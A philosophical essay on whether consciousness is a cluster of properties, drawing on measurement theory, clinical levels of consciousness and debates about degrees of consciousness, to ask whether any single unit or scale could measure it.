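# Whether consciousness is a cluster of properties, and why no single unit measures it

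## What it takes to measure something in a unit

Most philosophers and neuroscientists who ask what consciousness is use the word to mean having experiences, which is technically called phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, a phrase that Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay about bats made standard. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Doctors want to know how much consciousness a brain-injured patient has left, other researchers ask how much octopuses and machines have, and several groups have built scales that give the answer as a number.

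We measure length in metres and mass in kilograms. Many philosophers and scientists deny that consciousness could be measured in a similar unit, because they think it is a cluster of capacities and features that tend to occur together but vary separately. Others point out that a property with many parts can still come in degrees. To judge between them, we need to know what people mean by a "level" of consciousness, and what must be true of a thing before we can measure it in units.

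### Consciousness and its supposed levels

In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from wakefulness, responsiveness to the surroundings and self-awareness. There is nothing it is like to be a rock, but there may be something it is like to be someone who is asleep and dreaming, paralysed and unresponsive, or too dazed to know who they are.

A person's particular experiences can change by the second while her overall condition stays the same. A woman at her desk sees a mug, hears a lorry and feels an ache in one knee, and she is awake and alert throughout. Researchers call this overall condition a global state. Dreaming and sedation are different global states, though the same mug might appear in a dream. Much of the present debate about global states follows a 2016 paper by Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen. Páleník (2024) reviews that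 paper's successors and critics in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*

Neurologists often arrange global states in a single column, with alert wakefulness at the top and deep coma at the bottom. A level of consciousness is a position in that column. These are the main clinical conditions:

- Coma: the patient lies with closed eyes and nobody can wake them.
- Vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome: the patient has periods of wakefulness, with open eyes, but shows no behavioural sign of awareness.
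- Minimally conscious state: the patient shows definite signs of awareness, such as following a spoken command, but does so inconsistently.
- Delirium: the patient is awake but confused, with wandering attention and sometimes hallucinations.
- Locked-in syndrome: the patient is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, and may be able to communicate only with the eyes.

Doctors make these diagnoses largely from what patients do, so they can be wrong about what patients feel. Delirium and locked-in syndrome also fit the column badly. A locked-in patient may be as conscious as the doctor but move hardly more than someone in a coma. Delirium, as Páleník notes, seems to differ in kind from ordinary waking life, and it has no obvious place above or below other conditions.

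According to Páleník, anyone who talks of levels of consciousness makes two assumptions. The first is that when experience varies, some of the variation is in consciousness itself and not merely in perception, attention or memory. The second is that this variation runs along a graded scale. A person could accept the first and reject the second by holding that waking and dreaming are two kinds of consciousness, with neither ranked above the other.

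Lee also distinguishes how much of a property something has from whether it has the property at all. Objects differ in how much mass they have, but each either has some mass or has none. So whether one patient is more conscious than another is a separate question from whether some patients are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. Experiences can be more or less vivid, but this does not show that consciousness itself has amounts. Similarly, trees differ in height and number of leaves, but no tree is more of a tree than another.

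### Why length has a unit

Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, defines measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. A table is two metres long if the ratio of its length to one metre is two to one. The classic account of when such ratios exist goes back to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887, and it starts from what people can do with rods before they have any numbers.

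We can compare the lengths of two rods by laying them side by side with one pair of ends flush. If one sticks out at the far end, it is longer, and if neither does, they are equally long. The resulting order has to cover every pair of rods and be consistent, so that if *a* is at least as long as *b*, and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*. Real comparisons meet this standard only roughly. With four stones in a row, an insensitive balance may show no difference between each stone and the next, yet show that the first is clearly heavier than the last. A more sensitive balance then shows a difference between one of the pairs that seemed equal. Because better balances keep doing this, physicists feel safe assuming that weights have a single consistent order.

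Rods also join. Put *a* and *b* end to end in a straight line and the result, written *a*∘*b*, is a new rod that can go into comparisons like any other. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes spent decades working out which facts about order and joining are enough to justify numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give these:

- It makes no difference which rod comes first, or how one groups a row of three.
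- Joining the same rod *c* to both *a* and *b* leaves their order as it was.
- Two copies of a rod, joined, are longer than one.
- No rod is infinitely short compared with another, so enough copies of the shorter one always overtake the longer. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean condition.
- If *a* is longer than *b*, there is some rod small enough to join to *b* without making up the difference.

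From these facts it follows that one can give each rod a positive number φ such that

φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as long as *b*, and φ(*a*∘*b*) = φ(*a*) + φ(*b*).

Length can be measured by laying copies of a short rod end to end beside an object and counting them. If 40 copies match a table and 20 match a bench, the table is twice as long as the bench. With a rod half as long, the counts are 80 and 40, and the ratio is still two. The unit is whichever rod the measurer chooses. Changing it multiplies every measured length by the same number. No other change to the numbers would still give longer objects larger numbers and make the length of two objects laid end to end equal the sum of their separate lengths. Theorists call this extensive measurement.

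The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* compares laying rods end to end to measure length with placing objects together in one pan of a balance to measure weight. Electrical resistance is a similar case, in which resistors are joined by wiring them in series. Joining therefore need not involve size or space, but it must behave like addition, and many ways of combining things do not. For example, when two cups of water at 30 °C are poured together, the mixture is still at 30 °C, because mixing averages the temperatures instead of adding them.

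### Hardness, Celsius and metres

Temperature has an accepted scale, which suggests that "measurable" can mean several things. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured.

| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose nothing | What has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
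| Nominal | Footballers' shirt numbers | Any swap of labels | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | More or less, as well |
| Interval | Celsius temperature | Multiplying by a positive number, then adding a constant | Comparisons of differences, as well |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios, as well |

The Mohs scale of hardness runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. It is an ordinal scale, meaning its numbers represent only the order of the minerals, and this makes averages unreliable. Suppose one box holds talc (1) and corundum (9), and another holds fluorite (4) and apatite (5). The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first box looks harder. Replacing each number with its square root keeps all the minerals in the same order, so the new scale is just as good. But the averages become 2 and about 2.1, and the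 second box looks harder. Because the result depends on which numbers are used, neither average is a fact about the minerals. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, often with useful results, and he did not want to ban the practice. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

The Celsius scale gives meaningful ratios between temperature differences, but not between temperatures. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the warmer object is only about a tenth hotter. The Celsius zero is a convention, so the ratio of two Celsius readings depends partly on where that zero was set.

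Statisticians have disputed this scheme for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, saying that this use fails to answer old criticisms and ignores later developments in data analysis. They may well be right about the software, but the arithmetic of the boxes and the thermometers does not depend on that.

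### Composite quantities that do have units

A quantity can combine several others and still have a unit, as most quantities in physics do. Speed combines distance and time. Density combines mass and volume, and it doesn't add when objects are joined, since two iron bars side by side are no denser than one. Yet density has a unit, the kilogram per cubic metre, and ratios of densities are meaningful. Lead, for example, is about eleven times as dense as water.

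The law mass = volume × density makes this possible by fixing how volume and density trade off. For example, squeezing a gas into half the space doubles its density. The law depends on the fact that if one lump of lead balances one jar of water, and a second lump balances a second jar, then the two lumps together balance the two jars together. Luce and Suppes call this a distribution law and stress that it needs to be checked for each quantity. If lead were eleven times as heavy as water in small pieces but five times as heavy in large ones, it would have no single density.

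The law matters because the same parts can combine in more than one way. *Theory of Measurement* (Luce and Suppes, 1974) includes momentum and kinetic energy among its examples, and both are determined by mass and velocity. Suppose a 2 kg trolley moves at 3 metres per second and a 1 kg trolley moves at 5. Momentum is mass times velocity, so the heavier trolley has more of it, 6 kg m/s against 5. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity, so the lighter trolley has more of that, 12.5 joules against 9. "Which trolley has more motion?" has no answer until somebody chooses between the two quantities. But each quantity has a fixed rule for how much extra velocity makes up for less mass, and neither rule is arbitrary, because momentum and energy both appear in conservation laws.

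Health is a comparable case. In an example Páleník borrows from linguistics, one person may have worse cholesterol but better blood pressure than another. There is more than one acceptable way to combine the two into a verdict. Two doctors could write formulas that weight them differently, and no experiment on the two patients would show which weights were right. Lee counts health among the properties that have many dimensions but still come in degrees. That seems fair, since some people are plainly healthier than others, but such comparisons are far from enough to establish a unit of health.

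### Measuring without joining

Sensations are harder to measure than trolleys, because nobody can lay one sensation end to end with another. In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner tried to get round this by counting the just noticeable differences between a faint sound and a loud one. He assumed, without testing it, that each difference was an equal step in sensation. The physicist Norman Campbell later argued that the project was hopeless. As Luce and Suppes reconstruct his argument, measurement requires an operation that experiment can confirm or refute, the only known operation of that sort is joining, and psychology has no joining operation of its own.

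A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the matter from 1932 to 1940, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens proposed to settle it by defining measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules. For him, the interesting question was which kind of scale results. He also denied that measurement requires physical addition, even in physics. He wrote that one could make a set of standard weights with three suitably built balances, without ever putting two weights in the same pan.

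Under a definition this broad, numbering footballers counts as measurement. Luce and Suppes agree with Campbell that numbers must be based on testable facts about the things measured, but they think he was wrong that such facts come only from joining those things together. Their main counterexample is conjoint measurement, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964.

The method applies where two factors affect one thing, as the size of a reward and the wait for it both affect how much a person wants it. Suppose a woman is indifferent between £10 now and £12 in a week, between £12 now and £15 in a week, and between £15 now and £19 in a week. Each step up in money makes up for the same one-week wait. If money and waiting contribute separately to what she wants, the steps of £2, £3 and £4 are equal in value to her. Comparisons alone have produced a row of equal steps like the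 one the copied rods provided.

Whether the two factors do contribute separately is something one can test. The main conditions are these:

- Full order: she can compare any two offers, and her comparisons are consistent.
- Independence: if she prefers £12 to £10 at one delay, she prefers it at every delay, and likewise for delays at every sum.
- Cancellation: trade-offs must chain together. If £12 in a week matches £10 now, and £10 in a month matches £7 in a week, then £12 in a month must match £7 now.
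- No infinitely large steps: enough small steps in one factor eventually cover any gap.

There must also be enough different sums and delays for the matches to exist. If these conditions hold, one can assign a number to each sum and each delay so that adding the two numbers puts every offer in the right order. This gives an interval scale for each factor. The two scales share a unit, but the zero of each is arbitrary. Rescaling the numbers so that they multiply instead of add gives the form that physicists use for volume and density. With three or more factors, the cancellation condition follows if independence holds in a suitably extended form.

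These conditions can fail. Sugar improves coffee but ruins soup, so whether sweeter tastes better depends on the food, and independence fails. Olympic medal tables that rank by gold first give every country a place, so the order is complete, but they put a country with one gold and nothing else above a country with fifty silvers and no golds. No number of silvers is worth a gold in such a table, so there is no common unit in which to add them.

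Anyone proposing a scale of consciousness therefore has to answer three questions, in addition to the objection that consciousness has parts. First, can every pair of states or creatures on the scale be compared, so that they all fall into an order? Second, if the score combines several features, does some law fix how much of one makes up for a loss of another, or did the people who built the scale choose the weights? Third, does a difference or ratio between two scores correspond to anything in the patients, animals or machines scored?

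## Sleepwalkers, nightmares and the argument that consciousness is a cluster

A sleepwalker gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs. He must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs, and it seems obvious that anyone who sees things around him is conscious. But he is asleep, and it seems just as obvious that people who are asleep are unconscious. Nightmares cause a similar problem. Many people who say that sleepers are unconscious will also say that a woman having a nightmare about a lion is conscious, because otherwise the lion could not frighten her.

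In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman uses sleepwalking and nightmares to argue that there is no single thing for a science of consciousness to explain. He considers the concept of consciousness worthless in science but accepts that "conscious" is a useful word in conversation and medicine.

One reply is that the puzzles come from using words loosely. If we mean phenomenal consciousness, the dreamer is conscious but not awake, because there is something it is like to flee a dream lion. The sleepwalker is a harder case. His eyes guide his hand to the door handle, but there may be nothing it is like for him to see it. Sloman would not accept the reply even for the nightmare. He thinks "what it is like" is as ill-defined as "consciousness", and that authors use such technical terms in different ways while assuming that everyone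 knows what they mean.

### Sloman's argument

Having shown that everyday criteria conflict, Sloman turns to what minds consist of. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, divides a human mind into three layers that evolved at different times:

- Reactive mechanisms, the oldest, respond automatically to whatever triggers them.
- Deliberative mechanisms consider possible futures and form plans.
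- Meta-management, the newest layer, monitors the other processes and partly redirects them.

Consciousness in the ordinary sense draws on a large, ill-defined collection of capacities that this architecture supports, and creatures differ in which of them they have. Insects may have only the reactive layer. Rats may lack meta-management, and with it some kinds of self-awareness. A flea's awareness is therefore very different from a chimpanzee's. These capacities also change over a person's life, so a newborn cannot be aware of everything that a ten-year-old can.

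Sloman doubts that any subset of these capacities is present in every conscious creature and absent from every unconscious one. He thinks that researchers who favour different subsets are each attending to a small part of a very large system, like the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant. If there is no such subset, the question "Which animals have it?" may have no answer when asked about consciousness. Sloman would replace it with many questions about what animals and machines of different designs can do.

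He does this with introspection. A computer program that checks whether two stored values are equal is using information about its own state, so in a thin sense it introspects, as do all living things. People who ask whether a robot can introspect usually want to know whether it can monitor itself while doing something else, describe its own state in general terms (for instance, that it is working on a difficult problem), and keep those descriptions for later use. An engineer could answer these three questions separately, and the answers might differ.

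The weakest step is the claim that no subset of properties is privileged. Before modern chemistry, no list of visible features settled what was gold, but gold still had an underlying nature. Sloman thinks such comparisons fail because there is one physical world with one architecture, whereas there are many kinds of minds, each needing its own family of concepts. This is a good reason to expect fleas and chimpanzees to differ, but a much weaker reason to think they have nothing important in common.

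Someone impressed by the sleepwalker could draw any of three conclusions, and people often run them together:

- The word "consciousness" covers several concepts.
- Consciousness is one natural kind, whose features tend to occur together for a causal reason.
- Consciousness is one property that varies along several dimensions.

Each has different consequences for measurement.

### One word for several concepts

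In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compares it to a seventeenth-century confusion about heat. Experimenters in Florence used a single phrase, roughly "degree of heat", for what we now separate into heat and temperature. One heat source ranked as hotter than another when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but the order reversed when they compared how much ice each could melt in a given time. Similarly, a red-hot needle can melt a speck of paraffin, which a warm bath is too cool to do, but the bath can melt far more ice.

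Block thinks people make the same mistake when they confuse phenomenal consciousness with what he calls access consciousness. Information is access-conscious if the brain broadcasts it for free use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block included "rational" because of blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of the visual field. Yet if an experimenter flashes an X or an O there, they can often guess correctly which it was. Block does not count such guesses as access. He also describes how there could be experience without access. For example, a person might repress a vivid mental image and realise only after psychoanalysis that she had had it all along.

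In these terms, "Did the sleepwalker see the handle?" is at least two questions: whether information about the handle was available to his reasoning and speech, and whether seeing it was like anything for him.

A mongrel concept can include measurable quantities. Once physicists had separated heat from temperature, they could give each its own unit, now the joule and the kelvin. So if "consciousness" covers several concepts, it follows only that no single scale can measure them all. Phenomenal consciousness might still have its own unit. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without going in a circle and can only point to examples. But he takes it to be a real phenomenon, while Sloman regards it as one more ill-defined notion.

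### Features that cluster for a reason

All gold atoms have 79 protons, and nothing else does. Biological groups rarely have an essence of this sort, though philosophers used to expect every natural kind to have one. Richard Boyd proposed a looser model, the homeostatic property cluster, which Slater (2014) explains and criticises in *Natural Kindness*. Boyd defines such a kind by a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that keep them together. For example, robins share a song, a build and a red breast partly because they breed with one another, and a robin without the red breast is still a robin. If consciousness is a kind like this, then Sloman's failure to find a set of necessary capacities is what we should expect.

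Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, recommend studying consciousness the way doctors studied hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis only from the patient's history, an examination of the abdomen, and signs such as jaundice and fever. By looking at which signs went together, investigators distinguished a variety that spread in outbreaks from one that took longer to appear and had no obvious chain of transmission. They later linked the slower variety to blood transfusions, and eventually found the viruses responsible, first A and B and then C. Doctors still use the old signs as a rough guide, but they can now correct a diagnosis by testing for the virus.

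Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, divides the corresponding project for consciousness into four steps:

1. Collect markers, meaning anything that reliably indicates that a person is conscious of something. The most obvious is that she says so.
2. Use causal modelling to look for an underlying property that produces the markers and explains why they occur together.
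3. Study what else that property causes. Add new markers to the list and remove any that turn out to have another cause.
4. Check whether the property ever occurs without cognitive access, which would suggest that people can have experiences they are unable to report.

Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, argues that a new test can show that a person's report is wrong even if researchers validated the test by comparing it with such reports, and that similar corrections happen regularly in science. Biologists first identified genes by the patterns in which traits pass from parents to offspring. After discovering that genes are stretches of DNA, they could identify genes whose inheritance does not fit those patterns.

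Shea also shows that it is coherent to trust both tests and still accept the newer one's result when they conflict. As an invented example, suppose scientists apply an access test and a new test on 1,000 occasions.

| Access test | New test | Occasions | Person really conscious of the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 480 | 480 |
| No | No | 480 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 18 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 2 |

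The access test is right on 964 of 1,000 occasions, so it was a sensible place to start. But on the 40 occasions when the results differ, the new test is right 36 times. Nobody can observe the last column directly, so scientists would have to infer it by working out which underlying property best explains all the markers.

If this project succeeded, scientists would have something to detect, even if consciousness has no unit. A doctor can test whether a patient has a hepatitis virus. A laboratory can also count copies of the virus in a blood sample, but a patient with twice the count does not have twice the hepatitis. Global states may be similar. Whiteley (2022), in *Kinds and classification in consciousness science*, argues that categories such as dreaming and wakefulness are real and important for explanation. A scientist could learn to tell those two apart without ranking them.

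Bayne and Shea also grant that there may be no natural kind to find, in which case the project would fail. The philosopher Ian Phillips has objected that researchers disagree about the evidence from the start, and that different starting points could lead to different clusters. Bayne and Shea answer that nearly everyone accepts a common core of markers, including verbal report, intentional behaviour and memory of past events. They expect groups who start with different lists to converge as the lists grow, if there is a kind to converge on. That seems reasonable for adult humans, who can show most of these markers.

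Taylor raises a subtler difficulty about markers that researchers have wrongly left out. In one experiment, a word such as HOSPITAL appears between two other words, and the participant then sees HOS– and has to complete it with any word *except* the one shown. Researchers usually conclude that she consciously saw HOSPITAL if she writes HOST, and that she didn't if she writes HOSPITAL. But a participant who writes HOSPITAL may have seen it consciously and not trusted what she saw. Participants avoided the forbidden word more often when another team offered them money for getting it right, which supports this reading. Researchers would then have classed writing HOSPITAL as an effect of unconscious perception when it was an effect of conscious perception.

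One such mistake might not matter, because further study of the underlying property could reveal it. But suppose consciousness involves two natural kinds, and all the accepted markers come from only one. Researchers would find that kind, learn more about its effects, and keep treating the other as an unconscious process.

Slater criticizes Boyd's appeal to mechanisms. Up quarks always have the same charge, spin and mass, and there may be no mechanism behind this, only a basic law. Slater therefore thinks a stable enough cluster can count as a natural kind whatever holds it together. On this view, the features of consciousness could support reliable predictions even if nobody found a common cause. But without a known common cause, it would be harder to say what a detector was detecting when only some of the features were present.

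### When several kinds fit

Hepatitis turned out to be several diseases. Consciousness may also turn out to be several kinds of thing, but these may overlap, which would make them harder to tell apart. For example, every wide-awake human has a certain type of brain activity and also processes information in a certain way. A robot might process information in that way without having the brain activity. Studying more wide-awake humans will not show which of the two is consciousness, because they all have both.

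In *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, Chin (2015) calls this the multiple kinds problem and describes three pessimistic responses. Elizabeth Irvine recommends that scientists drop the concept of consciousness. Jesse Prinz thinks scientists can learn a great deal about human consciousness but will never know the nature of consciousness in general. David Papineau thinks the concept does not pick out exactly one of the candidates, so there is nothing further to know.

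*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) quotes an example from Papineau. Suppose that a community has a word for whale oil, and traders bring in a petroleum product that looks the same and does the same job. The word already applied to the new product if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant a substance from whales. Probably nothing in the community's earlier usage settles which it meant. Papineau thinks it is similarly unsettled whether "conscious" applies to a robot.

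Chin proposes that scientists may stipulate a definition of consciousness. Biologists use several definitions of a species, and Chin argues that they can legitimately choose among them depending on what they are studying. Consciousness researchers could do the same, as long as the evidence constrains their choices. Two laboratories might then reach different conclusions about the robot without either being wrong.

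Many people will find stipulation hard to accept. David Chalmers, whom Chin quotes, insists that either there is something it is like to be a mouse or there is not, and that nobody can define the mouse's experience into or out of existence. Chin thinks stipulation is compatible with this intuition. It could make scientific classification simpler, but knowing which definition a laboratory has adopted doesn't tell us whether an octopus is in pain.

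### The light and the lit room

Chalmers's remark about the mouse expresses the main objection to the idea that consciousness is a cluster. Having a point of view seems to be a single property. A person could lose her sight, hearing, memories and sense of who she is, and there might still be something it was like to be her. If so, what she lost would seem to be things she was conscious of, or could do because she was conscious, rather than parts of consciousness itself. However many capacities we list, it seems a further question whether anyone is there to have the experiences, and it is hard to see how the answer could be anything but yes or no.

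Lee suggests a way to accommodate this thought without denying that experience is complex. People often describe being conscious as having the lights on inside. Lee points out that consciousness in this metaphor could be either the light or the whole lit room. He calls the light *subjectivity*, which is what makes an entity feel some way at all, and the lit room *phenomenal character*, which is the way it feels to be that entity. Anything that has one has the other. But two people could be alike in what makes them conscious and still have different experiences, just as two rooms can have identical lamps and different furniture.

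According to global workspace theory, for example, being conscious means having a central workspace that makes information available to many other systems, such as memory and reasoning. Subjectivity would then be the workspace itself, and phenomenal character would include both the workspace and its current contents.

The lit room plainly has many dimensions, since colours can vary at every point of the visual field, and sounds, pains and moods vary too. It is much less clear whether the light has several dimensions. It might only switch on and off, have a dimmer, or come in different colours. Lee thinks we cannot tell until we understand better what the light is. Much of what Sloman describes, such as the differences between a flea's awareness and a chimpanzee's, could be differences between rooms. To show that the light is a cluster too, he would also have to argue that the two animals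 share no property that makes them both feel anything at all.

A property can depend on several others and still have a unit, as momentum and kinetic energy do. Colour has three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), but they don't add up to a total amount of colour. The dimensions of consciousness look more like those of colour, because no known law fixes how much extra vividness would make up for a weaker sense of self.

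The size of the room can't be the amount of consciousness either. A dark room has a size, so something with no experience at all could then have a large amount of consciousness. When people ask whether one state is more conscious than another, they are therefore most naturally asking whether the light can be brighter. If it can, and brightness is its only dimension, then states could be ordered from dim to bright, but a unit would also require equal steps of brightness.

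### Whether the light can be neither on nor off

Schwitzgebel argues that, dimmer or no dimmer, some creatures are borderline cases. It is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be them. He reaches this conclusion by elimination, since there are only four options:

- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious.
- A sharp line divides conscious things from the rest.
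- Some cases are borderline.

Philosophers who deny that consciousness exists are called eliminativists. Brian Tomasik and Jacy Reese Anthis defend versions of eliminativism close to Sloman's position. They hold that once we have described everything that happens in a brain or a machine, there is no further fact about whether it is conscious, only a choice about how to use the word. Schwitzgebel replies that even eliminativists will want a term for whatever psychological property is present in the cases that other people call conscious and absent in the rest. We can then ask whether that property has a sharp boundary. Those who think everything is conscious face a similar question. Most of them would deny that every scattered collection of electrons is a conscious being, even if each electron is conscious, so they too have to distinguish the collections that are conscious from those that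 aren't.

Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious states by pointing out that the leading scientific theories base consciousness on things that come in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through the brain or how flexibly an animal learns. A gradual change can still produce a sharp one, as when steadily cooling water freezes, but many properties of the water change together at that point. Researchers do not always find such a change when people fall asleep or go under anaesthetic, and they find none between simpler and more complex animals. If consciousness switched on while everything else barely changed, it would make almost no difference to what creatures think and do.

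Perhaps the change from no consciousness to some is sharp but tiny. Then some animal should have only a minimal amount of consciousness, and it is hard to say which. A lizard sees well, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences far more than one grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. If we continue this reasoning to the simplest possible sensory system, we arrive at something like a thermostat.

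The usual objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can conceive of it. We can imagine a snail having very faint experiences or none, but nothing in between, because even half an experience is an experience. The philosopher Michael Antony develops this objection by arguing that to grasp a vague concept such as baldness, we must be able to picture a series of cases from clearly not bald to clearly bald, with the amount of hair changing gradually. He argues that consciousness has no ingredient that could vary in this way. An ingredient of experience, such as a point of view, already implies consciousness, while a physical ingredient would favour one theory when the ordinary concept is neutral between theories.

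Schwitzgebel answers that the objector wants to imagine what a borderline conscious state is like, when such a state isn't definitely like anything. Nobody could do that even if such states were common, so our failure to imagine them is poor evidence against them. He adds that people can use a concept successfully without knowing its borderline cases, as people in 1500 did with "gold" and "alive".

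This answer deals with the objection, but it gives no example of a borderline state. Schwitzgebel's case depends on the assumption that consciousness arises from gradual physical features, as most scientific theories suppose. He acknowledges that someone who is more certain that consciousness must be either present or absent can reject that assumption instead.

If there are borderline cases of consciousness, a detector would sometimes have to give a third result besides yes and no. Such cases would still not provide a scale for measuring consciousness, since whether something is conscious at all is a separate question from how conscious it is.

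### Life or temperature

Biologists now know of viruses, which Lee gives as a borderline case, so it no longer seems necessary to draw the sharp line between living and nonliving things that people once thought obvious. In an interview with the podcaster Nick Jikomes, the neuroscientist Anil Seth recalled that many people also thought life was beyond physics and chemistry and required a special spark. Biologists came to understand life without finding any such spark.

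According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth's theory of consciousness* (2021), Seth draws on the same history to contrast life with temperature, which a single number can capture. Integrated information theory treats consciousness like temperature. Seth bets that it is more like life, which no single equation or measurement can usefully describe.

The comparison with life has a weakness, because experience does not seem to be just another thing that organisms do. The spark was supposed to explain things they do, such as growing and healing, and biologists could explain these one at a time. A list of explained capacities may still leave out experience. Sloman denies this, and Chalmers's remark about the mouse suggests why others do not. But the history shows that a strong feeling that something is simple and all-or-nothing can be mistaken.

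Seth nevertheless hopes for a consciousness meter. The blog Conscious Entities reports that he would base it on the complexity of the brain's response to a pulse, and that he thinks it could help us understand consciousness as thermometers helped us understand heat. He can want such a meter and still bet that consciousness depends on life. A heart monitor helps doctors tell whether a patient is alive, even though heart rate doesn't measure an amount of life.

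## Dreaming against light sedation and the problem of ranking conscious states

The kind of consciousness meter Seth hopes for would have to rank states of consciousness, and the people testing it would need to know part of that ranking already. Almost anyone would rank a woman who is awake and alert above the same woman under deep sedation. It seems harder to rank a woman dreaming that she is running for a train through a crowded station against one lightly sedated in a dentist's chair, who is dimly aware of a lamp and some voices and opens her mouth wider when asked.

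In their 2016 paper, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen used dreaming and light sedation as an example of two conscious states that are hard to rank. They gave two arguments against levels of consciousness, which Páleník, following Lee, calls the Determinacy Objection and the Ordering Objection. The Determinacy Objection is that being conscious does not come in degrees, so neither the dreamer nor the sedated person can be more conscious than the other. The Ordering Objection is that conscious states differ in several respects at once, so they may have no overall order. A person could accept either argument without the other.

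### Whether a point of view comes in degrees

To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen deny that anyone can have more of a point of view than anyone else. They compare consciousness to membership of the United Nations, where China has far more influence than Tuvalu but is no more a member. Hohwy is quoted in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) as saying that a person is always either conscious or not, though people vary in how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. He suggested that instead of asking how conscious a brain-injured patient is, doctors might ask whether she hears her family's voices at the bedside or only unintelligible noise.

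The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees, in The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing. He grants that other things we call consciousness have degrees. A patient going under an anaesthetic is only partly awake, and a walker may barely make out a shape in the mist at twilight. But he says it is definitely like something to be partly awake.

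Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the main objections to such degrees fail. Here he replies that a property can have degrees without being indeterminate, as mass does. Carruthers's patient shows that someone can be drowsy and still definitely conscious, but it doesn't follow that she is as conscious as her surgeon.

McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, defends the all-or-nothing view by comparing consciousness with colour. A coloured shirt has to be red or green or some other colour, and in the end some exact shade. Likewise, a conscious person has to be having some particular experience, such as seeing a face or tasting pineapple. When we call one shirt more colourful than another, we mean that it is brighter or more saturated. Even the drabbest shirt has a colour, and McKilliam thinks that a creature with any experience at all is conscious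 in just as full a sense as any other.

But mass has this structure too. Anything with mass has an exact amount of it, such as 2 or 5 kilograms. A 2 kg bag has mass just as truly as a 5 kg bag, yet it has less. Colour differs because exact shades, unlike exact masses, do not fall into a single order from less to more. McKilliam's comparison therefore works only if experiences are arranged like shades, which is what the two sides disagree about. The United Nations example has the same weakness, since it shows that some properties have no degrees but not that consciousness is one of them.

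The remaining objection to degrees of consciousness is the intuition that one can't have more or less of a point of view. This intuition has some force, especially for people who think of consciousness as awareness itself and not as what one is aware of. Lee thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and he argues that most theories imply that it does.

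### What "more conscious" could mean

Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "more conscious" makes sense, while some philosophers think it misuses words as "more married" would. Linguists call an adjective gradable if it combines with expressions such as "slightly" and "more than" and expresses a property that comes in degrees. Lee and Mankowitz conclude that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, is sometimes a gradable adjective with a minimal standard.

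"Wet" is an adjective of this type. A towel is wet if it has any water on it, but one wet towel can be wetter than another. "Tall" works differently, because having some height is not enough to make a person tall. If "conscious" works like "wet", Hohwy could be right that everyone is either conscious or not, and one person could still be more conscious than another.

Either side has to explain why so many competent speakers are wrong about a familiar word. Part of the trouble may come from the phrase philosophers use to define phenomenal consciousness. For example, "It is slightly like something to be a snail" is hardly normal English. Lee and Mankowitz answer the objection that such sentences sound wrong, and they also distinguish two interpretations of "phenomenal consciousness".

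Their argument rules out one quick way to dismiss the question about the two women. It is much weaker evidence that the question has an answer, because ordinary usage can be confused. The Florentine experimenters could use the phrase "degree of heat" grammatically while still treating two quantities as one.

### Which contents get in, and what they can be used for

The Ordering Objection starts from how global states of consciousness differ. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen propose two families of dimensions along which they vary. One concerns which contents a person experiences. A sedated person may perceive only fragments of a scene that an alert person would perceive whole. The other concerns what a person can use those contents for, such as acting deliberately or telling someone what she sees.

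Each of our two women surpasses the other in some respect. The dreamer sees a station, hears announcements and feels panic, but she probably cannot consider whether she needs the train, and she cannot tell anyone about it. The dentist's patient experiences much less but can act on a request. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen compare such cases with the health of economies. One country might have faster growth and another lower unemployment, and an economist could describe both economies in detail and still have no good answer to which is healthier.

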